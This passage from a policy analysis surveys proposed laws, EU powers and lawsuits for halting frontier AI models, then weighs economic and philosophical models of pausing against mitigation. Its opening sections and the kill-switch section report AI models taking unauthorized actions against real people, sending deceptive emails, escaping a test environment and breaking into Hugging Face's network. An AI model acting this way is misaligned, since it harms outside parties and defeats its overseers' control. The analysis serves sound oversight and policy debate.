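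These two cases show that the US government can have a frontier model withdrawn within hours, without a new law, and that leading companies will change their safeguards to get a model back on the market. They are poor evidence about whether officials can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, because neither case ended in a lasting refusal and no one knows what would have happened if both models had stayed on sale unchanged. China has hundreds of cases, but most of its tests concern what a chatbot says, so its record is also poor evidence about catastrophic risk.

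Later testing showed how narrow the American reviews had been. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, on cyber tasks. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including sending deceptive emails, and that Mythos took 17 of them. The institute had switched off important safeguards and given the models internet access, so it was not testing the products as sold. But the June dispute was about whether users could misuse Fable, and fixing a jailbreak does not stop a model from going beyond its instructions.

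The timing of a review matters too. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into another company's network during an internal evaluation. It traced the episode to early May and to agents testing an unreleased model. A review of nearly finished models would have come too late to prevent it. The August framework's reported limits on employees' access would help with internal deployment, but only for the month or less that the government has the model.

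## Laws and bills that would license, block or ban AI models

No American statute sets out when the federal government may stop an AI model, so officials had to use export law against Anthropic in June 2026. Several bills would fill this gap. They differ in which companies they cover, what triggers action, who decides, how much proof the decision requires, how fast the order takes effect and how the company can appeal. None has become law, so nobody knows how officials would use them.

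### State disclosure laws and the European power to withdraw a model

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. No official has to approve either the plan or the model. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that California has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state's attorney general has to rely on whistleblowers, news reports and suspicion.

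New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar. New York's legislature first passed a version that prohibited releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the prohibition. Illinois added audits by outside firms. In *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, Hashim expected such audits to become the minimum for any federal deal. None of the three states requires a license.

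The European Commission has a stronger power under Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets it require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can first hold talks with the company and accept binding promises instead. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. But this power concerns models on the European market, so a developer could go on training and using a model elsewhere after the Commission had kept it from European customers.

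### Where the American bills stand

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Eleven got through committee in the summer of 2026, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported. These are the main proposals that would let a government stop a model:

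| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | In the Senate since September 2025 | No release unless the developer takes part in federal testing |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | In the House since July 2026 | Emergency orders against training, release or internal use |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | New text from Rep. Lori Trahan | Government can block dangerous models |
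| AI Kill Switch Act | In the House since July 2026 | Shutdown orders after an incident |
| MONITOR Act | In the Senate since December 3 | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government can block models and limit the pace of progress |
| California package | Before the state legislature since December 7 | Temporary moratorium on self-improving AI |

The federal bills have very little time left, because any that have not passed when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be introduced again. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which would have created an AI safety office in the Commerce Department, was introduced two weeks before the end of the previous Congress and lapsed.

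Congress also has to decide whether a federal law should override state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act would still have overridden much of the California, New York and Illinois laws. As of December, the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would all leave stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

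### The 50-casualty test in the FRONTIER Act

The July text is the most detailed American design for an emergency halt. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

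- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

California's law uses the same figures, but only to determine which risks a company must write about and report. The bill does not specify how probable a risk must be to count as material, so two officials could disagree about whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic qualifies. It defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this could cover a model that is dangerous now even if the harm is years away, though a judge might well read it more narrowly. The test is also poorly suited to a model whose main danger is that it helps to build a more dangerous one.

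Emergency orders could apply to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, the opposite of what Barnett recommends. More efficient training could therefore let companies build dangerous models without becoming subject to the Secretary's orders.

#### How an order would work

Suppose the Secretary decides on March 1 that Heron, the hypothetical model from Salvador's licensing procedure, presents an imminent risk. The Secretary would normally have to warn the company and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger were too close to allow time for it. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the company received it. The company would have until March 11 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the case by April 10. At the hearing, the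 government would have to show "adequate evidence" for the order, but the bill does not define that phrase.

The provisional order would expire by April 15. To keep Heron suspended, the Secretary would need to issue a final order by then, with written reasons. That order would last 90 days, until July 14 if the Secretary issued it on April 15, and each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time. A company that disobeyed would owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who willfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

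The company could not go to court before the final order, except to argue that the law itself was unconstitutional. A judge reviewing the final order would decide only whether the Secretary had acted lawfully and reasonably, and the order would normally stay in force during the case. The export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, and a halt that long under this bill could begin and end before any ordinary court review.

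In other respects the bill would give companies more protection than they had in June. The Secretary would have to state what would end the order, publish final orders with sensitive details removed, and notify Congress within three days. No other official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could still try to restrict one under another law by giving a different reason, such as foreign military intelligence.

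An order could cover training and internal use as well as release. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, it would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. This would stop a company from evading the order by distilling Heron into a smaller model.

#### Who would notice the danger

Most of the warnings would probably come from independent verification organizations, private bodies that the Commerce Department would license. Each of the largest developers (*Congress moves at tech pace* counts roughly five) would have to hire one. The organization would report at least every six months and would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk. Like New York's hiring auditors, it would depend on the company that hired it, but the government could revoke its license if models it had verified proved unsafe.

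These organizations would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a high-risk model could pass if its expected benefits were large enough. Koessler and colleagues would have regulators make that value judgment, but the July text would leave much of it to private firms.

Trahan's revised version keeps these organizations and a power to block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards. Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July text, has not formally joined it, though Trahan has said they are still talking.

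### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill uses the same test of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The main difference from the FRONTIER Act is that the Commerce Department could not block a model on its own. It would have to petition a federal court and prove its case, and no other agency could suspend the model.

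Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Critics also disliked its rules for outside evaluators, who would have to register with the government but not get a license. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator who wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

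Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the bill's wording on state laws, which it said was "not precise enough". That wording would have overridden some rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Correcting it would not by itself change the court requirement or the rules for evaluators.

There is a reasonable argument for involving a court. In June, a judge could have asked for the evidence that the government's letter to Anthropic left out, and federal courts can issue temporary orders within hours in urgent cases. But the government would then have to assemble its proof before it could stop anything, and much of the evidence would be inside the company. If a model can do irreversible damage within days, it is safer to let officials act first. The FRONTIER Act, however, keeps ordinary judges out for up to six weeks. An order that expired within a few days unless a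 judge confirmed it would deal with both problems better than either text.

### Shutdown orders after an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act was a response to a break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The break-in came to light in July. Days after Hugging Face disclosed it, Reps. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down.

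The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct by a model caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. These figures are far lower than those in the FRONTIER Act, which makes sense because officials would be responding to past harm rather than predicting it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for having no working switch and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide exactly which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

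The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give a company a quick but weak first appeal against an order. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security, who gave the order, to reconsider it, and would have to obey it in the meantime.

The bill may not cover the kind of incident that prompted it. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes orders against "deployed" models made by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such models. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so whether the bill would have applied depends on how the agency defined deployment and loss of control. A kill switch also works only on copies of a model that the company controls.

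### Permission before release

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed licensing in a 2023 framework (Office of Sen. Blumenthal, 2023), then moved to a narrower bill in 2025. The bill would have the Energy Department test advanced models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer that refused to take part could not release its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated could release a model even after alarming results. The Energy Department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. In September 2026, the senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

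Senator Adam Schiff's December bill, the MONITOR Act, would go further by requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model, with independent organizations doing the verification. Schiff had argued in September for requiring independent monitors inside AI companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). Hashim and colleagues call the bill a full licensing regime that would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current practice. It would move the burden of proof to the developer, whereas the FRONTIER Act leaves it with the government. If approval applies only to release, however, a company could still use an unapproved model internally.

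The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that looked unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy argues that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their AI is widely used.

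Using government staff avoids the problem of evaluators who depend on the companies for business, but it requires the government to hire many of the experts that Guha and colleagues thought it lacked. The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other rules would not take effect for 18 months. Even at the fairly slow rate of decline that Salvador assumed, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by almost 80% in that time.

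### Limits on self-improving AI and superintelligence

The SAFE AI Act is also the first federal bill to directly address AI systems that help build their successors. CAISI could require companies to set and obey limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources used in development. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A limit on resources, such as chips, would be much easier to check than one on capabilities, but it would not stop AI systems from finding more efficient training methods.

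The more modest Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop new models on their own. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents it as a response to Pacing the Frontier, a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Monitoring would not itself stop any development, but without it a regulator would find it hard to set the limits that the SAFE AI Act allows.

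California legislators introduced a package on December 7, 2026 that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, as well as safety standards, stronger human oversight and plans for emergency shutdown (KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026)). The state is a natural place to try this because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters there. The moratorium's effect would depend largely on how it defines self-improving AI. AI already writes most of the code at leading developers, so a broad definition could stop much of their ordinary work, while one limited to research without any human involvement might stop almost nothing.

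Congress could also override a state moratorium. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) warns of a possible conflict with the Great American AI Act, which would block state laws on model development for three years. Obernolte and Trahan released the act as a draft in June, but nobody has formally introduced it. The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, and Trahan's newer bill takes the opposite approach to state law.

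Senator Bernie Sanders wants a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. His proposal is the closest of them all to the scientists' call against mirror life, because it would forbid something that nobody is yet known to have built. But superintelligence, unlike mirror bacteria, is not easy to define. A law that banned only a finished superintelligence would apply too late to prevent one, so it would have to stop some earlier model or training run, which again requires a threshold for computation or capability.

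### Asking a court to stop development

Some groups have gone to court instead of waiting for legislation. On November 12, 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, Claims Journal, 2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

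Those warnings make it awkward for the companies to call the danger imaginary. But the plaintiffs still have to prove that building a model is an unfair business practice. Private plaintiffs under California's main unfair competition law must also show that they lost money or property, which is difficult when the feared harm has not happened. If they won, a judge without the staff or procedures that the bills would provide would have to decide which models count as the most advanced, what evidence would let development resume and how to check that the companies had stopped.

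## Arguments and models: halting versus mitigating

A judge or official with the power to stop AI development would still have to decide when to use it. Nobody can compare a world that halted with one that carried on, so people argue from general principles and mathematical models. These can show which assumptions are needed to justify a halt, but not whether those assumptions are true.

### The precautionary principle

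The best-known version of the precautionary principle is the weak form in the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. The declaration states that if there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to prevent it. A government that accepts this principle cannot refuse to require safety tests merely because nobody has proved that AI could cause a catastrophe. But the declaration does not specify which measures are cost-effective, so supporters and opponents of a halt can both agree with it.

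The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) sets out the strong form of the principle. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, specified in *We support the precautionary principle* (2001) that the proponent has to prove "the harmlessness of the activity". No developer could prove that about a frontier model, so this rule would stop nearly all frontier training.

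In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including precaution, because regulation usually creates risks of its own. Blocking a nuclear plant may mean burning more coal, and blocking a drug may leave patients untreated. A halt to AI could likewise delay a cure or lead to a conflict over enforcement. Supporters of a halt would then have to prove that halting was harmless, which they can't do either. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice the risks of a new technology and overlook the risks of doing without it.

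The objection defeats the strong form as a general rule, but philosophers and Sunstein himself have proposed narrower versions that avoid it. Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) borrows from John Rawls the idea of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner thinks this is reasonable only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could realistically lead to outcomes that nobody could accept.

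Frontier AI arguably meets most of these conditions. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe are unreliable, and almost everyone finds extinction unacceptable. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because although a healthy person with a good income might care little about becoming richer, someone with a fatal illness could care enormously about a cure. The cautious option also has to guarantee a tolerable outcome, and a halt can't rule out other disasters.

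Sunstein would replace the precautionary principle with a rule that applies only to catastrophes. If the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, governments should take special precautions, while considering their costs and any new dangers they create. This rule supports strong safeguards for frontier AI, and perhaps a halt, but only after governments compare them with less expensive ways of reducing the danger.

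Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), says a precaution should be proportionate to the threat. The version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it, and among the precautions that pass this test, the less burdensome ones are better. Suppose a government bans frontier training because scientists have described a plausible way for AI to cause a catastrophe. If there is an equally plausible way for the ban to cause one, such as a war over a secret data center, that standard of evidence can't justify the ban. The government could require stronger evidence of both dangers or choose a narrower halt that is less likely to start a war.

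### The value of waiting

Economists have another argument for caution, which holds even for people who do not mind taking risks. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered land that people could develop but never restore. If people expect to learn more about the land's value, leaving it alone has an extra benefit, called option value, because they can still develop it later.

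Suppose a developer is thinking of releasing a model's weights, which it could never take back. The release would bring benefits worth 10 if the model is safe and harm worth 50 if it is dangerous, and there is a 15% chance that it is dangerous. The expected value of releasing it now is

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 50 = 1

so release looks slightly worthwhile. Now suppose that a year of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, and that the delay would reduce the benefits from 10 to 9. The developer would release the model only if it turned out to be safe, and the expected value would be 0.85 × 9 = 7.65.

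The advantage of waiting depends on learning something from the year of testing. If the testing revealed nothing and the developer released the model anyway, waiting would reduce the expected value from 1 to 0.15. The advantage also depends on the release being irreversible, because a developer that could recall a dangerous model before it did much damage could learn by releasing it. Waiting also causes irreversible harm, since people who die of a disease that the model would have helped to cure cannot benefit later.

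Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, a new technology improves faster than the old one, and each industry can switch to it at any time. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster, after which some of the industries that switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

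In the main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case a disaster would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology when disaster struck would be unable to stop using it, and the damage each year would be one to five times the value of their output. The estimated chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Ideally, the industries where a disaster would do the least damage adopt the technology first and the others follow. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year.

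In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, full adoption of a technology that improves by 3.8% a year should take almost 60 years. A better technology should be introduced more slowly because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. Private companies would adopt it too fast, since they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government could improve on this by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk looks low enough.

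The model supports slow deployment more than a halt to training, because it concerns the use of a technology that already exists. It also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate however much they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that some early experiments would be worth the risk if people learned mostly through use. Years without incident would also be much less reassuring if an AI system could behave well until it was strong enough to escape control.

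### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows how much a pause has to achieve. About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the 8.2 billion people alive. Suppose that a future AI system would prevent all of these deaths and that a pause delays it by one year. The pause then costs 62 million lives, while extinction would cost 8.2 billion. Counting only people alive today, the pause pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by

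62 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.75 percentage points

for example from 10% to 9.25%.

Few technologies prevent all deaths, and a pause is much easier to justify if AI's benefits are smaller. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a year's pause has to cut the risk of extinction by just 0.075 percentage points to break even. If AI would instead give each person ten more years of life, 62 million people would lose those ten years during a year's pause. In an extinction, everyone would lose about 50 years on average, the 40 they could otherwise expect plus the extra ten, so the pause would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.15 percentage points.

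Counting future generations changes the result even more:

| What AI would do | Whose lives count | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent all deaths | People alive today | 0.75 points |
| Give everyone ten more years | People alive today | 0.15 points |
| Prevent a tenth of deaths | People alive today | 0.075 points |
| Prevent all deaths | People alive today and 100 future people for each of them | 0.0075 points |

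Some estimates of the number of future people are far higher. Haggstrom recalls in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom, in a 2013 paper, valued a cut in existential risk of one millionth of a percentage point at at least 100 million lives. By that estimate, even a cut this small would justify a year's delay in which 62 million lives were lost.

But a delay can also increase the chance of extinction. If advanced AI would have protected people from a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction through war or engineered disease, a one-year pause has to cut the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points to avoid raising the total risk. This threshold is the same however many future people one counts, so future generations strengthen the case for a pause only if it makes extinction less likely overall. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from AI against these other risks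 and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent from AI could be a rational gamble for humanity.

### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In the simplest version of the model, AI raises incomes by 10% for each year that people use it, and each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction. People should keep using it until

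v = g/δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. With these figures, g/δ is 10. In the United States today, v is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes around $40,000 a year. People become less willing to risk their lives as they get richer, so v rises with income, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

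How long this takes depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same benefit, and v rises slowly. People should then use AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, extra income loses its value much faster, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5, which is already below the value of life, so they should not start.

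In a second version, people face the risk only once, when they adopt the technology. Jones calculates the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting:

| How fast extra income loses its value | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ just above 1) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

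When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited income justifies little more risk than 10% growth does, because extra income soon adds almost nothing to people's well-being. Longer lives justify much more risk. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years, and extra years of life do not lose value the way extra income does. By Gardiner's condition about gains, worst-case planning therefore fits fairly well if AI mainly makes people rich, but badly if it greatly extends their lives.

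Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because the many people born later would live longer too. This last result depends heavily on the assumption that longer lives make the population permanently larger or faster-growing.

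Jones warns that the extinction probabilities in the simple version are invented. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would reject. And it leaves out the possibility of making AI safer by waiting, which Houlden (2024) adds in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code behind the results on pauses, and the new version supports a pause for some input values. An error like this is a good reason not to base policy on a single model.

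### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher long known for warning about extinction from AI, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. In the simplest model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, people have 40 years left to live on average, and a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy as long as the chance p that it kills everyone satisfies

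(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which means any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be about 33%.

These figures compare launching now with never launching. The more useful comparison is between launching now and launching later, after more safety research. For this, Bostrom derives the waiting time that gives people alive today the longest lives on average:

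t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best time to launch is now. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best wait is about eight months for an initial risk of 20%, and nine years for one of 50%. In both cases, the chance of extinction at launch would still be about 19%.

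The model's advice to launch quickly at moderate levels of risk comes partly from its assumption of a constant 2.5% death rate. That rate gives the right life expectancy, but it is more than three times the actual rate of 0.75%, because most people now alive will die decades from now. The model therefore greatly overstates the harm of waiting a year. With the actual death rate in the same formula, the best wait for an initial risk of 20% is about 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch is about 6%. The true difference would be somewhat smaller, since today's population will die at a faster rate as it ages.

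Later versions of the model put the pause after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest at that point, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then take more time before deploying it. In one scenario, developers need five years to build the system, and the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly from then on. The best pause is about nine months if the initial risk is 20%, and 16 months if it is 50%.

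The pauses depend directly on these rates of progress, which are guesses. The advice also depends on developers being able to hold and study the system safely while they wait. This is doubtful, given the reports of internal models that companies could not contain even during testing. Someone could also steal the system during the pause. If failed containment is the main danger, a halt has to come before developers build the system.

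Another version of the model adds testing. Nobody knows at first how risky the system is, and it fails each test with a probability equal to the actual risk, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four tests out of five. In the five-year scenario, even tests this weak change the best policy to launching soon after good results and waiting after bad ones. The average wait rises from 1.3 years to 3.2, and the average risk at launch falls from 20% to 17%. Choosing the launch date based on test results works better than fixing it in advance, provided that whoever is in charge will act on a bad result.

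#### Whose interests the model counts

Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. Among them, the old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch, while the young and healthy lose less by waiting. Giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favor launching sooner. Older people may prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want an earlier launch for their parents' sake, and Bostrom thinks these preferences roughly cancel out.

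Haggstrom objects that the model ignores future generations and what people actually want. Most people would probably not accept a 95% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, or even a 1% chance, in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He also thinks that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* added that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk everything for a tiny chance of immortality.

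Bostrom replied that he does not think only existing people's interests matter, but that it is useful to work out what one part of a more complicated ethical view implies. That is a fair defense of the calculation but not of using it as policy advice, and the paper explicitly does not recommend any particular policy. The objection about consent is harder to answer with a model because it concerns who may take the gamble rather than whether the odds are good.

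### The case for halting

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause would apply only to the race toward ever-larger models, not to all AI development. If the laboratories refused, the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium. Developers would use the time to agree on safety rules that would make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Gans (2024) points out that economists usually worry that companies adopt new technology too slowly, whereas the letter claimed that AI was moving too fast.

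No leading laboratory stopped. The letter's terms were also hard to reconcile, because nobody had a method for proving a powerful model safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and six months was very little time to develop one.

The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no time limit, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement is narrower than the letter because it would not restrict ordinary AI products. But it does not specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, or which training runs count as steps toward superintelligence.

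Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want a global ban that also covers the largest concentrations of computing power and research into better algorithms. They think developers using anything like current methods would almost certainly lose control of a superintelligence, which would then kill everyone. If they are right, stopping is the better choice in nearly all the models above. Even in Bostrom's, a 99% initial risk that falls by 1% a year would justify waiting about 35 years. The ban follows from their estimate of the danger, so an opponent has to dispute that estimate or show that the ban would fail.

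The best objection to all three proposals is that time alone does not make AI safe. If researchers need to study stronger systems to learn how to control them, stopping before those systems exist may achieve little. An early pause that seemed pointless could also make people less willing to accept a later one when it would do more good. Supporters of a halt can answer that governments also need time to set up inspections, train officials and negotiate with each other, none of which requires a more dangerous model. That answer is convincing if governments use the halt to do these things.

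### The case for safeguards without a halt

A mitigation-only response would rely on safeguards and never stop development. Few people defend this pure form; Decker, for instance, accepts short delays when a situation looks dangerous. But four serious arguments support continuing development in most circumstances.

#### Lost benefits

A halt delays any benefits the next models would bring. The break-even calculation includes this loss, and a pause is still worthwhile if it would cut the risk by about a percentage point. A halt on the most powerful new systems would leave existing models in use, along with specialized ones for medicine. The size of the loss would depend on how many of the lives that AI might save require a system more powerful than those.

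#### Learning from use

Developers discover many problems only after people start using a model, and they learn something from each generation about controlling the next. A long halt would mean losing some of these lessons. But developers can learn this way only while their mistakes are small enough to survive. During a halt, companies could also keep studying the models they already have, which may be enough to occupy safety researchers for some time. Learning from use is therefore a good reason to keep today's models in use, but a weaker reason to build a model whose first serious failure people might not survive.

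#### A sudden jump when the pause ends

Chips and training methods could keep improving during a pause. If they improved at the rates Salvador assumed, after three years a company with the same budget could do the equivalent of a training run 64 times as large. AI might then advance in one very large step instead of a series of small ones that each gave people a chance to adapt. Bostrom adds that a long enough pause could let people build dangerous models on ordinary consumer hardware, where no government could control them.

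This is a good argument against ending a pause all at once. A government could instead let developers resume in stages, with each run at most twice as powerful as the last and tests in between. Six doublings would close a 64-fold gap, and at four months each they would take two years. The 64-fold estimate is also probably too high, because a pause would reduce spending on chips and leave researchers with fewer large experiments to learn from. But regulators would have to account for better training methods when setting the size of each step, and estimates of how fast those methods improve differ widely.

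#### Less careful rivals

If only careful developers stop, less careful ones may take the lead. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its promise to pause. Suppose that a careful company has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds a superintelligence now and a 3% chance if it waits a year, while its rival has a 15% chance. If q is the probability that the rival gets there first because of the delay, waiting reduces the overall risk only if

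3% × (1 − q) + 15% × q < 5%

which means that q has to be below about 17%. A company with a two-year lead could safely wait, but one with a lead of two months probably could not.

Bostrom therefore favors a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new agency and ends by itself when a rival catches up. Its drawback is that it would be short, because the leading developers are currently at most a few months apart.

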